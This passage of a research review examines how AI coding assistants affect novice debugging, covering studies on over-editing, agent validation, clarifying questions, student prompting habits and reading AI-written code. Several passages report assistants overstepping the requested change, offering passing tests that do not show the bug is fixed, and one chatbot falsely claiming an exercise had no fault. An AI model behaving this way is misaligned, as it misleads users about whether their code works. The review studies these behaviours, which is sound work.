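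*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes an extreme case in which GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 to fix an off-by-one error that needed a one-line change. That repair and the one-line fix passed the same five tests. Across the models tested, asking them to keep as much of the original code as possible cut excess editing by about a third and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 points. Among 530 heavily over-edited repairs, 64% added defensive checks and 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects, as `return 0` does in the replacement above.

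Agents seem to do better on larger projects. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took successful patches by 18 models, removed one block of changes at a time and reran the tests. On the main benchmark, made up of bug reports and other requests from real Python projects, an average of 89% of the agents' code blocks were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86% of the human developers'. The agents' patches were more than twice as long, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. A broader measure, which also counts some code as needed even if the tests pass without it, put the agents slightly behind the developers, so the safest reading is that agents are about as good as developers at avoiding unnecessary code.

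The two kinds of result don't really conflict. Precision measures a model's repair against the smallest possible one, while Goel and colleagues compare models with professionals, who also write more code than is needed to pass the tests. A novice debugging one short function is closer to the first case, although the models tested for precision are older.

Goel and colleagues also found that temporary print statements and scratch scripts almost never appear in an agent's final patch. Leaving them out keeps the code clean, but someone who reads only the finished code sees none of the observations that led to the repair.

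### What the agent's passing tests show

Agents often run checks before they finish, and a message that the tests pass sounds like verification. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how many of these checks concern the bug. They had OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol work on 110 real issues and recorded 3,730 checks that it ran after its first edit. They reran each check on the original faulty code, the agent's version and the developers' fix.

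The reasoning is simple. If a check also passes on the faulty code, its passing cannot show that the fault is gone. Suppose an agent has moved the count in `passing_mean` but kept the strict comparison, and then runs three checks:

| Check (cutoff 50) | Original function | Agent's version | Correct function | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80 gives 70 | Pass | Pass | Pass | The edit broke nothing here |
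| 40, 60, 80 gives 70 | Fail | Pass | Pass | The misplaced count is fixed |
| 50, 60 gives 60 | Fail | Pass | Fail | The code matches the agent's own assumption |

Of the 2,548 passing checks that Xu and Wu could compare in this way, 46.0% also passed on the faulty code. Another 14.5% failed on the faulty code but would also have failed on the developers' fix. Only the remaining 39.5% did what a user would hope for, failing on the faulty code when they would have passed on the developers' fix. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a repair after passing some checks, none of which distinguished the faulty code from the repaired code.

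A repair can be correct even when the evidence for it is weak. When Xu and Wu told the agent whether each passing check also passed on the original code, endings with weak evidence fell to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% when they gave it a general reminder to consider what the check covered. The share of issues the agent resolved stayed at about 66%. The weak checks matter more to the user, who may take them as a reason to trust the repair. The study may also overstate the problem for agents that reproduce a failure before editing the code, because it ignores everything before the first edit.

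The rate depends on the model and on the software around it. On a shared set of 20 tasks, it was 18.9% for gpt-5.6-sol and 40.5% for its sister model, gpt-5.6-terra. Requiring gpt-5.6-sol to plan first and verify before submitting lowered its rate to 8.3%. The tests that agents add can also catch other bugs. When Goel and colleagues planted new bugs in repaired code, these tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files.

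### Whether the assistant asks

Running more checks would not correct the last row of the table, because the agent would write them under the same assumption. The agent could instead ask the user whether a score equal to the cutoff counts. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask such questions. It removed one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming tasks and let the models ask for them before writing code. One of its ten types of missing detail covers this case, with the sample question "Are the endpoints inclusive". Models often assumed the missing details and wrote incorrect code. More reasoning improved their code but barely improved their ability to spot what was missing.

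*CONTRA*, a later paper by the same group (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), measures this. With a simple prompt that let it either ask or write code, GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the questions it needed to ask. Its questions were useful 59% of the time, so the main problem was asking too rarely. The paper's method takes a possible question, writes programs for two plausible answers and runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the question is worth considering. For `passing_mean`, the scores 50 and 60 would reveal the difference. With this method, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the questions it needed to ask.

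Both papers concern writing new code, and newer models may ask clarifying questions more often. Debugging may be harder in one respect, because the faulty code is also evidence of what the user wants. For example, the `>` in the student's function looks deliberate. Asking a model to keep as much of the original code as possible is a good way to limit rewriting, but it may also make the model less likely to change that `>`.

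Instructions can require an assistant to ask questions. In the *SWE-Clar* benchmark (2026), agents build software for a simulated client and are instructed to clarify critical details, such as the expected inputs and outputs, before they start. A student can add a similar instruction to a prompt. Some teaching tools change the assistant's behaviour much further by withholding the answer.

Current tools are very good at forming a hypothesis, locating the fault and repairing it, at least for short programs with a complete description. The other two debugging steps, noticing a failure and verifying the repair, depend on knowing the right answer. A tool can detect a crash, a failing test or an impossible result, such as a mean of passing scores that is below the cutoff. It cannot detect that 60 is the wrong answer for 50 and 60 unless someone has told it what the function is for. In a programming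 course, most of that information is in the assignment. A student can paste it in within seconds, but has to realise that the assistant doesn't have it.

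## Explaining the failure: from testing hypotheses to requesting fixes

A student who sees `passing_mean` return 46.7 for the scores 40, 60 and 80 knows that something is wrong but not what. The next step in debugging is to guess the cause and test the guess. A student with an AI assistant can skip that step and ask for working code.

### Two prompts for one failure

Suppose two students paste the same function into an assistant. One types, "It returns 46.7 for 40, 60 and 80, but should return 70. I think it also counts the 40. Is that right?" The other types, "It returns 46.7 but should return 70. Fix it." The first student's prompt states a hypothesis, while the second's is a fix request, a prompt that asks for working code and offers no diagnosis.

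The assistant may send both students nearly the same reply, with the count moved and a sentence about indentation, but the first student can compare it with a guess. If the guess was right, the student learns that their reasoning from the symptom to the cause was sound. If the student had instead blamed the total, the assistant would point out that the total is correctly 140 and that the count is wrong. A student who privately blames the total and asks only for a fix gets a working function and may go on believing that the total was the problem.

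A student who asks the assistant to confirm their own hypothesis still leaves the testing to the assistant. Printing the count would show a 3 within seconds, and that evidence doesn't depend on the assistant being right.

| What the student does | Who forms the hypothesis | Who tests it | What the student learns from a correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the count, sees 3, asks how to leave out the 40 | Student | Student | How to write the repair |
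| Asks whether the function also counts the 40 | Student | Assistant, if anyone | Whether the guess was right |
| Asks for a fix | Assistant | Assistant, if anyone | That there is a version that returns 70, plus whatever the student takes from the explanation |

### The fix-request loop

The most detailed record of novices asking AI for fixes comes from Rahe and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* In late 2023, they gave 37 students from a first-semester Java course at the University of Hamburg an exercise and the option of using a GPT-3.5 chatbot.

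The exercise contained a class called `Dog` that mishandled null, Java's value for "no object". Students first had to write a few lines that made the class crash, then add the missing check. Passing null wherever possible didn't work, so they had to trace the code to find which method failed and when. Rahe and Maalej designed the exercise so that GPT-3.5 could not reliably solve it, and only 8.8% of the 80 solutions it generated for the first part were correct. An automatic checker tested each submission, and students could submit as often as they liked.

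Fourteen students never used the chatbot. The other 23 averaged about seven prompts each, and 17 of these students asked for a complete solution at least once. The most common type of prompt asked for a corrected version of code that hadn't worked, although two students together sent 26 of these. Only 12 prompts asked for an explanation. Five of those asked what was wrong with some code but left out the error message, and only two asked why a generated answer had failed.

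Many students got into a loop. They submitted code, the checker rejected it, they asked the chatbot for a new version, and the checker rejected that too. In 62% of the cases where the chatbot had generated code between two submissions, the second submission was closer to the generated code than to the student's previous one. Rahe and Maalej reviewed these changes by hand and found that 54.3% of the submissions did exactly what the generated code did, while 2.5% applied something the chatbot had explained in words, even though 97.1% of the generated solutions came with an explanation.

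Replacing so much code at once makes a failed run less informative. Consecutive submissions were 82.2% similar on average when the student had not used the chatbot in between, and 64.1% similar when they had. Small edits can be thoughtless too, as Gale and Sentance's school pupils showed, but a student who changes one line and sees a different result can connect the two. After replacing the whole approach, a student learns from a rejection only that the new version doesn't work either.

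Most of the students seem to have turned to the chatbot when their own ideas ran out, not to avoid the work. No student's first submission was generated code, the first prompt came after 6.4 minutes on average, and most students had made at least two attempts before asking for code. Once they started asking the chatbot for fixes, the loop resembled the trial-and-error editing that novices did before AI, except that the chatbot supplied the edits.

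Chatbot users also took longer, at 26 minutes compared with 15 for the others, but the chatbot may not have been the cause. Students who were stuck had more reason to use it, and the difference was not significant among those who finished the exercise.

In one session, the chatbot failed repeatedly and then told the student that the faulty class had no fault, so the exercise had no solution. The student, who had no explanation of their own to compare with the chatbot's, concluded that the study was a trick and quit.

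### When the assistant succeeds at once

The loop continues only while the assistant's replies fail. If each reply works with the same probability p, regardless of earlier replies, a student who keeps asking until one works needs 1/p requests on average, and all but the last fail.

| Chance that a reply works | Average number of requests | Average number of failed replies |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8% (GPT-3.5, first part of the exercise) | 11.4 | 10.4 |
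| 76.9% (GPT-3.5, second part) | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 0.01 |

A model that has misread a task tends to misread it again, so real replies aren't independent and the bad loops can be even longer. Current models are close to the last row on short exercises with a complete description. On the Hamburg exercise, a student using one of them would probably send a single fix request and submit a correct answer.

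This saves the student a frustrating half hour, and the loop was a poor form of debugging anyway. But each failed reply also gave the student a reason to doubt the chatbot and look at the code. If the first reply works, the student tests hypotheses only before asking. In Hamburg, students worked for several minutes before asking and usually made a couple of attempts. Students who expect the assistant to succeed may ask sooner, but data from GPT-3.5 can't show whether they do. Rahe and Maalej found that students who regularly used generative AI devoted a larger share of their requests to code and a smaller share to general information, but this is a correlation among 23 people.

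A teacher who compared chat logs from 2023 and 2026 might therefore see the loops disappear and conclude that students had become better at debugging, although the newer logs would contain even less evidence of diagnosis.

Some loops of repeated fix requests will persist even with better models. If a student pastes in `passing_mean` without the assignment text, the repaired version may keep the strict comparison, and the course's checker may then reject it for a score equal to the cutoff. Replying "it still fails" gives the assistant very little information. A student who asks which scores fail, and tries 50, has nearly found the problem.

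Another Hamburg student got stuck even though the chatbot had generated a correct solution. The checker rejected it because the method's first line contained the word `static`. The student pasted in the checker's message and received a corrected version, but copied only the body of the method and left the old first line in place. The student then repeatedly told the chatbot that the error was still there, and took nine minutes to get from the first correct solution to an accepted one. A better model wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the remaining mistake was in the student's copying. Comparing the two first lines would have revealed it.

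### A semester of prompts

One difficult exercise may push students towards requesting fixes. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary coursework instead in *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective*. (SRL stands for self-regulated learning, which covers how students plan, monitor and evaluate their own work.) They logged conversations with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in two runs of a beginners' Python course in Japan. They analysed 1,290 prompts about specific tasks from 71 students and linked these students to 17,190 code submissions.

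| Type of help | Share of prompts | What students asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 67.0% | The meaning of an error message (33.8%), a correction (21.4%) or a check of their code (11.8%) |
| Implementation | 16.8% | How to write something, or the code itself |
| Conceptual | 14.6% | A concept, the meaning of some code or of the task, or an example |
| Reflective | 1.6% | An explanation of working code, or a better way to write it |

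Ma and colleagues conclude that many students used the assistant to react to problems and rarely to plan or reflect. That seems right, but the 67% is not the share of prompts that requested fixes. Half of the debugging prompts asked what an error message meant, which is a sensible way to start forming a hypothesis. Requests for a correction or for new code made up only about 30% of all prompts. The coding scheme also has no category for stating a hypothesis, so "I think the count is wrong, please correct it" and "please correct it" would both count as requests for a correction.

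The study also examined which type of prompt followed which within a task. Of all these transitions, 55.0% went from one debugging prompt to another. That is moderately higher than the roughly 45% (0.67 × 0.67) expected if the order were random, given that 67% of prompts were for debugging. Conceptual and implementation prompts also followed their own kind more often than chance would predict, so students tended to keep asking for the same type of help. Those who had asked what an error meant were more likely than expected to ask that again, and less likely than expected to ask for a correction next. This doesn't fit a simple progression from asking questions to demanding fixes.

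More than half of the 635 sessions contained a single prompt. In another 80, the student sent at least three debugging prompts in a row, a pattern Ma and colleagues call Debugging-Persistence. These students submitted code an average of 11.9 times per task, compared with 4.8 in the single-prompt sessions, but scored about the same. The gap in submissions appeared on both easier and harder tasks. Repeated prompting may not have caused the extra submissions, because a confused student is likely to prompt and submit more often.

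In one of these sessions, the student had to print a string with quotation marks around it, but put double quotation marks inside a double-quoted string, which Python can't read. The assistant's correction dropped the inner marks, which made the line valid but wrong for the task. The student pasted in the faulty line again and didn't describe the expected output until the fourth prompt. The assistant then gave a line that would have passed, but the student retyped it with extra spaces and needed three more prompts to remove them.

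Ma and colleagues describe this as a narrow cycle of trial and repair, and the student never asked why the quotation marks clashed. But the assistant also went three prompts without being told the requirement. The student could have supplied both a hypothesis and the requirement by saying, "I think the inner marks end the string too early, but I need them in the output."

Another student did better just by testing a small hypothesis about how Python works. The assistant had named a function's parameter (the variable that receives the input) `input_str`, and the student asked whether it had to have that name. On learning that it could be anything, the student wrote a version using `word` and asked whether that was also correct.

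### How students ask and what they do with the answer

A prompt doesn't show what the student does with the answer, and some students may start testing hypotheses only after they receive it. A student who types "Fix it" may paste in the repaired `passing_mean` without reading it, or may apply its two changes one at a time. Moving the count changes the result from 46.7 to 70. Changing `>` to `>=` makes no difference for scores of 40, 60 and 80, so a curious student may wonder what it is for, try a score of 50 and discover the second fault.

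*RelianceScope*, a framework by Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RelianceScope*, separates these two halves. It rates both the request for help and the use of the answer as passive, active or constructive, which gives nine combinations. A general request for a fix is passive, a question about a specific problem is active, and asking the assistant to confirm a hypothesis is constructive. Copying an answer is passive. Using it is active when the student analyses it, for instance by correcting a mistake it points out, and constructive when the student adapts it, for instance by experimenting with the code. For `passing_mean`, the extreme combinations look like this:

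| Prompt | Pastes in the repaired function | Applies one change at a time and reruns |
|---|---|---|
| "Fix it" | Passive request, passive use | Passive request, constructive use |
| "Does it also count the 40?" | Constructive request, passive use | Constructive request, constructive use |

Jin and colleagues applied the framework to 79 students in an introductory web programming course, who built a to-do list with help from GPT-4o mini. They divided the chats and code edits into 427 segments, each about one piece of knowledge. Students were passive in both respects in 44% of the segments, and the two ratings differed in 46%. One student repeatedly pasted the task instructions into the chat, a very passive way to ask for help, but then used the answers to write the code independently, which the prompts alone would not have shown.

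More engaged requests tended to go with more engaged use of the answers, but the association was weak (0.092 on a scale from −1 to 1). Students who were passive in both respects usually stayed that way in the next segment. They relied on the chatbot in much the same way whether or not they already knew the material, so they weren't saving their effort for the parts they still had to learn.

The 44% covers segments with no visible sign of deeper engagement, because a segment's rating reflects its most engaged behaviour. It could still be too high, since reading an answer and moving on counts as passive, and a student who reads carefully may understand a great deal without typing anything. It could also be too low, since Jin and colleagues left out 11 logs in which students had pasted in code from elsewhere, presumably another chatbot, and those students may have been the most reliant of all.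 The task was to build something in six small steps, so the percentages don't transfer directly to debugging.

In the survey that followed, 17 of 91 students said they had trouble working out what to ask or how to phrase it. Some couldn't isolate what they didn't know, asked broad questions, and got back more of the solution than they wanted. This is a serious problem in debugging, because asking a precise question about a failure requires a partial diagnosis. A student who has no idea why `passing_mean` returns 46.7 won't know to ask whether it counts the 40, and a request for a fix may be the only prompt that comes to mind.

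### Students who keep the diagnosis

Other studies are less pessimistic. In *Debugging with an AI Tutor*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues studied 20 introductory programming students at three points in time and found that they did not treat a teaching chatbot as their main support for debugging. The study also found unproductive uses of the chatbot. Students who don't rely on a chatbot may still rely on a friend or a teaching assistant. *How Do Novice Programmers Solve Code-Tracing Problems When ChatGPT Is Available?* (2025) likewise reports much more independent problem solving than expected.

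The best evidence involving strong models comes from *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in which 16 people thought aloud while repairing difficult queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. They could use GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for most tasks. Half had used SQL for less than a year, although they weren't necessarily new to programming. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same tasks, it solved them in 90–100% of its runs, so the participants could have handed nearly all of the debugging over to the model.

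Only 25.7% of the 136 prompts asked the model to diagnose the fault, repair the query or otherwise take over the work. The rest asked for help with understanding or with one limited step. One participant asked whether the bug was that the query always compared a month with the starting month instead of the previous one, which is a hypothesis in the strict sense. Another suspected that the query still counted bonus points in months when the customer had missed a target, a fault very similar to the misplaced count in `passing_mean`, and asked for a fix. Sullivan and colleagues class this prompt as handing over the work because it requests a repair, even though the participant had already supplied a diagnosis. The 25.7% figure therefore overstates how often participants left the explanation to the model.

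In eight task attempts, participants began by checking a repair the model had proposed, before working on one of their own, and then adopted or changed the model's repair. They still debugged in these attempts, but after the model had given its answer.

The five undergraduates were the most careful. More than half of their prompts asked only for help with understanding, compared with 29% of the graduate students' prompts, and one of them asked for "just a small hint". None of them pasted in the task description when they showed the model a query. Some participants deliberately left information out so that the model couldn't solve the problem for them, although others may not have known what to include. This restraint probably led to fewer correct solutions, since people with access to the model succeeded in only 23 of 43 attempts, well below what the model could do by itself.

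Participants who agree to explain their thinking to a researcher may think more than they otherwise would. One professional said that when busy at work, they would probably just paste the query into the model to find out what was wrong. The sample was also small and came partly from a mailing list for database practitioners. Still, the study shows that people don't automatically stop forming hypotheses when a model can do it for them.

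Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, examined 962 prompts that 105 first-year students at the University of Sydney had recorded in journals. In 12.4% of the prompts, students gave evidence from their own system, such as an error, along with a hypothesis or question about it. That share rose from 6.4% in the first week of the analysis to 24.7% in the last, as more students had systems that could fail. In another 15.8% of the prompts, students handed over the whole problem. The course used tools that require little conventional programming. Students also chose which conversations to report, so the true share of handed-over problems may be higher.

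In a subset of 27 regular contributors, about two thirds of the variation in prompt type was within individual students. The same student would delegate one problem and analyse the next, so it would be misleading to divide a class into students who think and students who copy.

### What the logs can show about thinking

A typed hypothesis shows that the student formed one, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the student didn't. A student may print the count, see a 3, work out the cause and still type "Fix it" because that is quicker than moving the line. Shakiba and Chaffey judge each prompt separately, so they count a bare "fix it" as delegation even if the student gave a full diagnosis one prompt earlier. Ma and colleagues say that their patterns do not directly measure what students were thinking.

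Other records can narrow the possibilities. A print statement in an earlier version of the code suggests that the student tested something. A student who requests a fix two seconds after an error message has had little time to think. Asking students to think aloud reveals more, but it may change how they work.

The data could support three conclusions about hypothesis testing. It might be degraded, meaning novices still test hypotheses but do it worse than they would without an assistant. It might be displaced, meaning the assistant does it instead or nobody does. Or it might be unchanged.

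These studies can't establish that AI degrades hypothesis testing, because none of them has a good enough comparison. The Hamburg students chose whether to use the chatbot, the Japanese students all had access to one, and Sullivan and colleagues gave each person only one task without the model and treat the comparison as exploratory. The baseline without AI is also low, since even professionals rarely state a testable hypothesis.

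Sullivan and colleagues found that their participants reasoned about queries much as people had in studies from before language models. This was not true of the Hamburg students who submitted one generated solution after another.

When novices send fix requests, diagnosis is best described as "displaced". The assistant explains the failure, and any diagnosing the student does happens before the request, after the answer or not at all. How often this happens depends on the task, the student and the moment, so a single percentage from any of these studies would be misleading. A better model makes displacement easier because it makes fewer of the mistakes that sometimes sent students back to the code. But a student who lets the assistant explain one failure may still be able to explain the next, and only a test without the assistant could show whether they can.

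## Finding the fault in code the assistant wrote

A student who knows that `passing_mean` counts too many scores still has to find the line responsible. In the worked example, the student had written the function. Suppose an assistant wrote it instead, with the same two faults:

```python
def passing_mean(scores, cutoff):
    passing = [s for s in scores if s > cutoff]
    return sum(passing) / len(scores)
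```

This version behaves the same as the student's eight lines for every list of scores. But finding the fault is different, because there is no `count` to print, no separate loop body to step through and no oddly indented line. Someone who reads Python well will quickly see that the function divides the sum of one list by the length of another, but a CS1 student who has never seen a list built inside square brackets may not realise that there are two lists.

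### Reading code without having written it

The student who wrote `count` knew what it was for, so they could tell that a printed 3 was wrong. With the assistant's version, the student has to infer what each part should do from code that may be faulty. People have the same problem when they debug each other's programs, and Katz and Anderson found that students searched other people's code differently from their own. But the person who wrote the code can usually explain what they meant.

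In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people, mostly students, to repair Java code that GitHub Copilot had written. In one program, Copilot had copied numbers from the sample answer into the code. One participant thought the numbers must have "some special meanings" and was confused to find that they had none. Another pointed out that you can ask a human programmer about their ideas. A current assistant will explain any line on request, but if a student asks why a function divides by `len(scores)`, the reply may both identify the fault and repair it.

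Students may not know what their program contains. Balepur and colleagues asked participants which functions and page elements existed in the program they had just submitted, and which of two equivalent snippets was theirs. Those who had used the agent did much worse on these questions, and on questions about what a snippet was for. The gap disappeared on questions that showed a snippet and asked how a given change to it would affect the page's behavior. This suggests that agent users could still reason about code they were shown, and that their main difficulty was knowing where to look. The participants were not beginners, though, and a CS1 student could easily struggle both to find the relevant code and to reason about it.

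Assistants' code also gives few visual hints that something is wrong. A beginner's own program often contains a syntax error that comes with a line number, or a stray indent that looks wrong. Eleven of Tang and colleagues' 28 participants praised the style and readability of Copilot's code, and 11 of the 14 who hadn't been told where it came from didn't realise that a model had written it. Programmers may also inspect such code less closely. In an eye-tracking experiment with 21 programmers, Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, found that they paid less visual attention to Copilot's code than to code by human pair programmers, although the two were about equally readable. Less attention doesn't necessarily mean more missed faults, though, because a programmer can spot a fault at a glance.

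Students can also find it harder to spot faults in code they wrote themselves. A student who typed `>` because it seemed right will probably miss the error when rereading the code. One participant in Tang and colleagues' study said that they would "fall into the same traps" when debugging their own code, whereas Copilot approached the problem differently.

### How well beginners read an assistant's code

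The most direct evidence on CS1 students comes from Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*. In late 2024, they gave five small tasks to each of 32 students who had completed one introductory Python course. For each task, the student read another beginner's description of a function and predicted what the function should return for three inputs. The student then saw code for the same problem by Code Llama, a model that is now very old, and predicted what that code would return for the same inputs. Half of Code Llama's functions were faulty, and the researchers reminded the students that the code might contain bugs.

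A student passed a part of the task only by getting all three predictions right. Across the 160 tasks, students passed the description part 59.3% of the time and the code part 32.5% of the time:

| | Predicted the code's output | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the description (95 tasks) | 40 | 55 |
| Did not understand it (65 tasks) | 12 | 53 |

Some students failed on the code because they had misunderstood the problem. But even those who had just shown they understood it got the code wrong more often than right. Students also did significantly worse when the code was faulty.

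In one problem, the function should reverse every word in a list and then sort the list, so "cat", "dog" and "bee" should become "eeb", "god" and "tac". A faulty version by Code Llama does both, but then reverses every word again and returns "bee", "dog" and "cat". Each line is valid Python and matches its comment. The comment above the extra line describes the second reversal, so the fault looks deliberate. To notice anything wrong, a student has to know that `word[::-1]` reverses a word, and one participant had never seen two colons used like that.

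Eighteen of the 32 students mentioned Python features they didn't know, and 13 mentioned unfamiliar library functions. Code Llama tended to write the compact Python that professionals use, while introductory courses usually teach plain loops. Unfamiliar code can make a student suspect the wrong line. One participant concluded that a function was wrong because it called itself, which is a standard technique known as recursion.

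The study didn't ask students to point to a faulty line, but their comments give some idea of whether they could. Half of the students (16) said they had seen that some code was wrong without being able to predict its output. Ten of them could say exactly where the code departed from the description, while the other six could tell there was a bug but not how it related to what the function should do. The 32.5% therefore probably understates how often students could find a fault, since someone can identify the bad line and still get the output wrong.

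Zi and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. On at least one task, 29 of the 32 students gave the same answer for the code as for the description, although the code returned something else. Only three said they had assumed that the code worked. Automation bias is a plausible explanation, but a student who can't read `word[::-1]` might also guess that the code returns the intended result, and would then give the same answer.

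A bigger limitation is that all the code came from Code Llama. Without code by teachers or classmates for comparison, the study can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the code being written by AI and how much from the students being beginners. Current models can also write plain loops if a student asks, which would remove some of the unfamiliar syntax, but the student would still have to work out what each line was meant to do.

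The students in that study had to read the code themselves, but the 21 novices in Adeeb and Muldner's *How Do Novice Programmers Solve Code-Tracing Problems When ChatGPT Is Available?* (2025) could ask ChatGPT instead. After a short video lesson on the basics, they used ChatGPT to learn about `for` loops, then worked out the output of four programs that each contained one, with ChatGPT still available. They thought aloud as they worked. They did substantially more of the problem solving independently than the researchers had expected from earlier reports of over-reliance.

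This is encouraging, because Zi and colleagues' students also checked whether code was correct mainly by tracing it by hand. However, working out what a program prints is only part of finding a fault in it, and thinking aloud may have made the participants more careful.

### Small faults in correct code

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of beginners repairing an assistant's code. It covers 917 students in a first C course at the University of Auckland in the second semester of 2025. In a graded take-home lab, they worked on up to five short exercises and needed to solve two for credit. Students described each task to GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, which wrote the function. The platform then ran hidden tests on the function.

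If the function failed, the student received it unchanged, along with the failing test. If it passed, the platform had the same model plant a realistic fault in it. The model produced five altered versions, and the student received the first one that compiled but failed a test. In about 7% of turns, none of the five qualified and the student got the correct code. The interface didn't show whether the platform had planted a fault. Students could edit the code or send another prompt, but the platform altered nearly every correct reply, so they could rarely finish an exercise by prompting alone.

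The planted faults were small. These are some of the common ones, with the number of characters a student would have to insert, delete or replace to undo them:

| Exercise | Correct code | Planted fault | Characters to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the negative numbers | `int count = 0;` | `int count;` | 4 |
| Count the negative numbers | `count++;` | `count += 2;` | 4 |
| Find the last zero | `return i;` | `return i + 1;` | 4 |
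| Sort part of an array | `if (array[i] > array[j])` | `if (array[i] < array[j])` | 1 |
| Add binary numbers | `int carry = 0;` | `int carry = 1;` | 1 |

Pădurean and colleagues analysed 2,636 sessions, each covering one student's work on one exercise. These contained 6,071 bug-fixing turns, in which the student had just received faulty code. The main comparison concerns sessions in which the very first reply was faulty:

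| After a faulty first reply | Planted fault | Failure arising from the student's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code | 67.6% | 45.4% |
| Student sent another prompt | 31.5% | 51.7% |
| Share of edits that led to working code before any further prompt | 92.2% | 63.3% |
| Median size of the edit | 4 characters | 24 characters |
| Average number of runs while editing | 1.51 | 2.15 |

Students repaired about 62% of the planted faults and 29% of the other failures without going back to the assistant (the first row multiplied by the third).

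The median edit was four characters, about what it takes to undo a single planted fault, so students generally changed only the faulty expression. Most of them needed only one run, so they were probably not trying changes at random. Beginners can evidently find a small fault in code they didn't write when they have a failing test and the code is otherwise correct.

When a failure came from the prompt, students often had to look for the mistake there instead of in the code. In one session, the student asked for a function that reversed part of an array, although the exercise was to sort it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the function as requested, so searching it for a faulty line would have wasted time. The student noticed the mistake in the prompt and asked for a sort instead. The new function contained a planted fault, which the student had to fix in the code.

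Students seem to have recognised this difference fairly often. When they followed a first reply of this kind with another prompt, the two most common changes were correcting the function's signature (its name, inputs and output type) and adding to the task description. After planted faults, the most common type of prompt across all turns gave the assistant guidance on the fix. The same would apply to `passing_mean` if the student's prompt had asked for scores "above" the cutoff, because the mistake behind the `>` would then be in the prompt.

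### What the Auckland figures leave open

The study didn't measure whether students would have noticed the faults. Pădurean and colleagues warned them beforehand that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read the code carefully. The platform then gave them a failing test, which showed that the code was wrong and narrowed the search. For example, if a function returns 5 instead of 4, the `return` line is a sensible place to start. A student whose assistant writes a faulty `passing_mean` may get neither a warning nor a test.

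Programmers may debug code differently when they know an assistant wrote it. Tang and colleagues told half of their participants that Copilot had written the code, and this group fixed 57.7% of the faults, compared with 44.6% in the other group. The informed group also searched more and reported a higher mental workload. Each group had only 14 people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but the result suggests that the Auckland students were more careful than they would have been without the warning.

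The platform planted faults only in code that had passed every test, so a small repair was always enough, while the other failing functions could be wrong in any number of ways. The comparison between the two kinds of failure therefore doesn't show that planted faults cause students to edit more or succeed more often, and Pădurean and colleagues reject that interpretation.

The students probably differed as well. A student got a planted fault in the first reply only if their prompt produced a correct function. Students who understood the exercise would have written such prompts more often, and would also have been better able to repair the code.

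Easier exercises also produced more of the planted faults. Counting negative numbers and finding the last zero, which nearly everyone solved, accounted for about 81% of the planted faults in first replies but only 53% of the other failures. Only about half of the students who tried the binary addition exercise solved it, and GPT-4o-mini's first function for it was seldom good enough to receive a planted fault. When Pădurean and colleagues compared students within each exercise, the shift towards editing was clear in the two easy exercises but not in the sorting or matrix exercises. Binary addition had too few planted faults to tell. The difference in success appeared in all four exercises with enough data.

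Students didn't always edit the code, even though editing was the only way forward. Across all turns, not just the first, they responded to 48% of planted faults with another prompt. In 87% of those cases, the next function would have been correct if the platform hadn't altered it. Prompting again would usually have worked outside this lab, so the 67.6% is weak evidence of how often students would search the code themselves if the assistant could do it for them. The students were also working at home, and the logs don't record whether anyone pasted a faulty function into a different assistant and copied back the four-character fix.

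The functions were also short. A student can read every line of a function that finds the last zero in an array, which isn't feasible for a project with dozens of files. The Auckland results support a claim about local repair in small programs, which is still useful because small programs make up much of a CS1 course. Whether planting faults also teaches students to debug is a separate question.

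### One's own code, the assistant's and a stranger's

After the lab, about 64% of the Auckland students agreed that they understood their own code better than code by an AI model, and fewer than 6% disagreed. No study appears to have tested whether students also find faults more easily in their own code. Researchers would have to time CS1 students, or track their eyes, while they looked for similar faults in their own code, an assistant's code and another person's code. Al Madi compared AI-written with human-written code but measured attention rather than fault-finding. Tang and colleagues measured repairs, and 12 of their participants had just finished an introductory Java course, but all of the code came from Copilot.

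The closest timed comparison is in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). Its 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each participant wrote one short program alone, produced another with a chat assistant (Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model), and only read the task description for a third. They didn't know they would have to search for faults later.

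The experimenter then planted four faults, such as a reversed condition or a number off by one, in each of the two programs the participant had produced. The third program, which the participant had never seen, contained five. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code, without running it.

| | Own code | Code produced with the assistant | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
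| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked places that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People understood code they had produced with the assistant slightly less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than code they had never seen. The first difference was barely statistically significant. Two of the three unseen programs were also AI-written, so the large gap in the last column reflects unfamiliarity rather than human authorship.

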